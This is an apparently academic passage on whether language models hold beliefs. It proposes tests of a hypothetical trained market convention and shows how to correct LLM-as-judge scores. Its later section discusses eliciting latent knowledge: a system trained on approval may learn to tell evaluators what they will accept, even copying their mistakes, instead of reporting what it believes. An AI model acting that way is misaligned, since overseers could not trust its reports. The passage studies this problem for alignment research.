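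Even if we describe drawing conclusions and accepting corrections as practices too, a general practice of drawing conclusions needs something to draw them from. The researchers could combine the rule about the scales with countless facts, and the model can't have rehearsed an answer for each. If one lasting state supplies the right answer in nearly all these cases and changes after a one-sentence correction, a dispositionalist would call it a belief. A representationalist would still want to look inside the network.

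A double dissociation, in which one copy could only state the rule and the other could only follow it, would not prove that the network stores beliefs and skills in separate places, because the two copies were trained differently.

### Other explanations for the results

A model may already associate the gesture with refusal. *ICLWorld* addresses this with three versions of each rule that require different conduct in the same situation, so a fixed habit can satisfy at most one. In the market, moving the scales to the left could mean a refusal for one set of copies, an invitation to offer more for another, and a promise to keep the goods for somebody else for a third. A model that did well only on the refusal version would probably be relying on its earlier association.

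Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the rule. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour on a test of discrimination, the training also made each model more typical, so an average of other models' behaviour became a better predictor of its behaviour too. To control for such changes in the market experiment, the researchers could train one more copy on an equal number of dialogues in which nobody moves the scales. Any improvement in this copy would come from practice at bargaining.

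Role-play is harder to rule out, because the town is fictional and the dialogues read like stories. The model might follow the town's bargaining customs in a scene just as it would follow the rules of magic in a fantasy novel. To check, a user could say that she is flying to the town tomorrow and ask for practical advice. She could also ask the model to write a scene in which a tourist misunderstands the gesture. If the tourist makes the mistake in the scene and the model still advises the user correctly, it is distinguishing what a character thinks from what it tells a user is true.

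Deference is mainly a problem for the revision test. A model that accepts anything a user says will accept that the convention has changed, and Sokol and colleagues got several models to abandon well-known facts by appealing to trust. The researchers could vary who announces the change. A notice from the market's managers should carry more weight than a remark from a buyer who wants to keep haggling, and a notice about another town shouldn't change anything. Someone who believed the rule would distinguish between these messages, whereas a merely deferential model would tend to accept them all.

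Grading the statements also needs care. Suppose another language model does the grading, and it accepts 90 per cent of correct statements of the rule and rejects 90 per cent of incorrect ones. It would mark 86 per cent of statements as correct after documents, 21 per cent after dialogues and 14 per cent in the control, when the true figures are 95, 14 and 5. Transfer would still be 0.1, because error rates that are the same in all three conditions shrink both differences in the fraction by the same proportion.

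Now suppose that the dialogue-trained copy chats so knowledgeably about scales and prices that the grader rejects only 70 per cent of its incorrect statements. The grader would then credit it with the rule 38 per cent of the time, and transfer would come out at 0.34. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a score like this:

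corrected score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. The unrounded score of 0.384 gives (0.384 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.14, which is the true score.

The researchers would have to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each copy, by having people mark a sample of that copy's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and found that assuming the same error rates for both when correcting the scores could lead to high confidence in the wrong one. In Lee and colleagues' worked example, about 200 human-marked answers are needed to narrow the margin of error to 5 percentage points either way. Conduct is easier to score, since a simple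 program can check whether the buyer names another price.

It is also unclear what would count as equal training. A document can state the rule in twelve words, while a dialogue needs a page to show it once. Cook and colleagues found that the text of one program could substitute for up to 100 worked examples in training a model, although both groups of models had first practised with other programs. If the researchers matched the number of words, the document-trained copy would meet the rule far more often. If they matched the number of times the rule came up, the dialogue-trained copy would read much more about bargaining. They would do better to train several copies on different amounts of each kind of text and see whether transfer levelled off as the amount increased. If transfer to statement stayed near 0.1 however many dialogues the model read, too little training would be an unlikely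 explanation.

### Whether a system's knowledge can be elicited

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how developers could train an AI system to report what it knows, even about things the developers can't check. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. One difficulty is that a system trained to give answers people approve of may learn to predict their approval instead of reporting what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

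They distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system itself considers most likely. For example, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can make an honest call that is wrong. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. During training, developers can reward an answer only according to what an evaluator thinks of it.
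2. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation.
3. A capable system that reports its own best guess and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict can then earn equally high rewards in training.
4. If the training method has no preference between equally capable systems, it may produce either.
5. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, the second system will give the evaluator's wrong answer.

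In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and all the labels are right. The system could learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These would produce different labels only when a fault was too subtle for the engineer to notice. The problem would be worse if the engineer made predictable mistakes during training, because a fully capable system would then score higher by copying the mistakes than by labelling the code correctly.

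The word "impossibility" in the title overstates what Friedl and colleagues prove. Their theorem says that no training method of this kind is *certain* to produce an honest system, and it gives no estimate of how often one would fail. The argument also depends heavily on the fourth step, since actual training might favour one of the two systems, perhaps because it is simpler. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system performs optimally under any change of circumstances and that it divides the world into the same variables as its developers do. They also assume that the system has beliefs, which they represent as a causal model of its surroundings, so the theorem can't help show whether language models have any.

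The market experiment avoids part of the problem because the researchers invented the convention and always know whether a statement of it is correct. But they can't directly check whether a copy takes the rule to be true or has only learned what an examiner will accept. To test this, they could add a statement to the documents that visitors wrongly think the gesture means the goods are sold, then have such a visitor ask the question and mark the answer. A copy that has only learned what the examiner will accept should give the visitor's mistaken answer.

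This would rule out one sort of prediction, but a more sophisticated copy might predict what the researchers behind the visitor wanted to hear. Kripke's sceptic raised a similar difficulty about addition, since any finite set of answers fits more than one rule. So no list of questions could prove that a model believes the rule about the scales. The same is true of people, but we still have good reason to think some explanations of what they say are better than others.

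The theorem covers training methods that depend only on a system's behaviour, so it leaves open what researchers could learn by looking inside the system. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that it is often hard to establish introspection from accurate self-reports, and looks instead for computation shared by a model's decisions and its reports about them. In the market experiment, researchers could find which component the dialogues had changed and disable it. If the copy then lost both its correct conduct and its few correct statements of the rule, the two probably had a common cause.

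*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a partial remedy: requiring a system to state the hidden factors behind its predictions explicitly in ordinary language. Developers could then ask it whether something is the case, and not just what a person would say about it. The method is meant to capture only beliefs that the system can put into words, so it might reveal a rule that the dialogue-trained copy could state but had not disclosed. If the copy has only learned how to respond to the scales, there may be no such statement to elicit.
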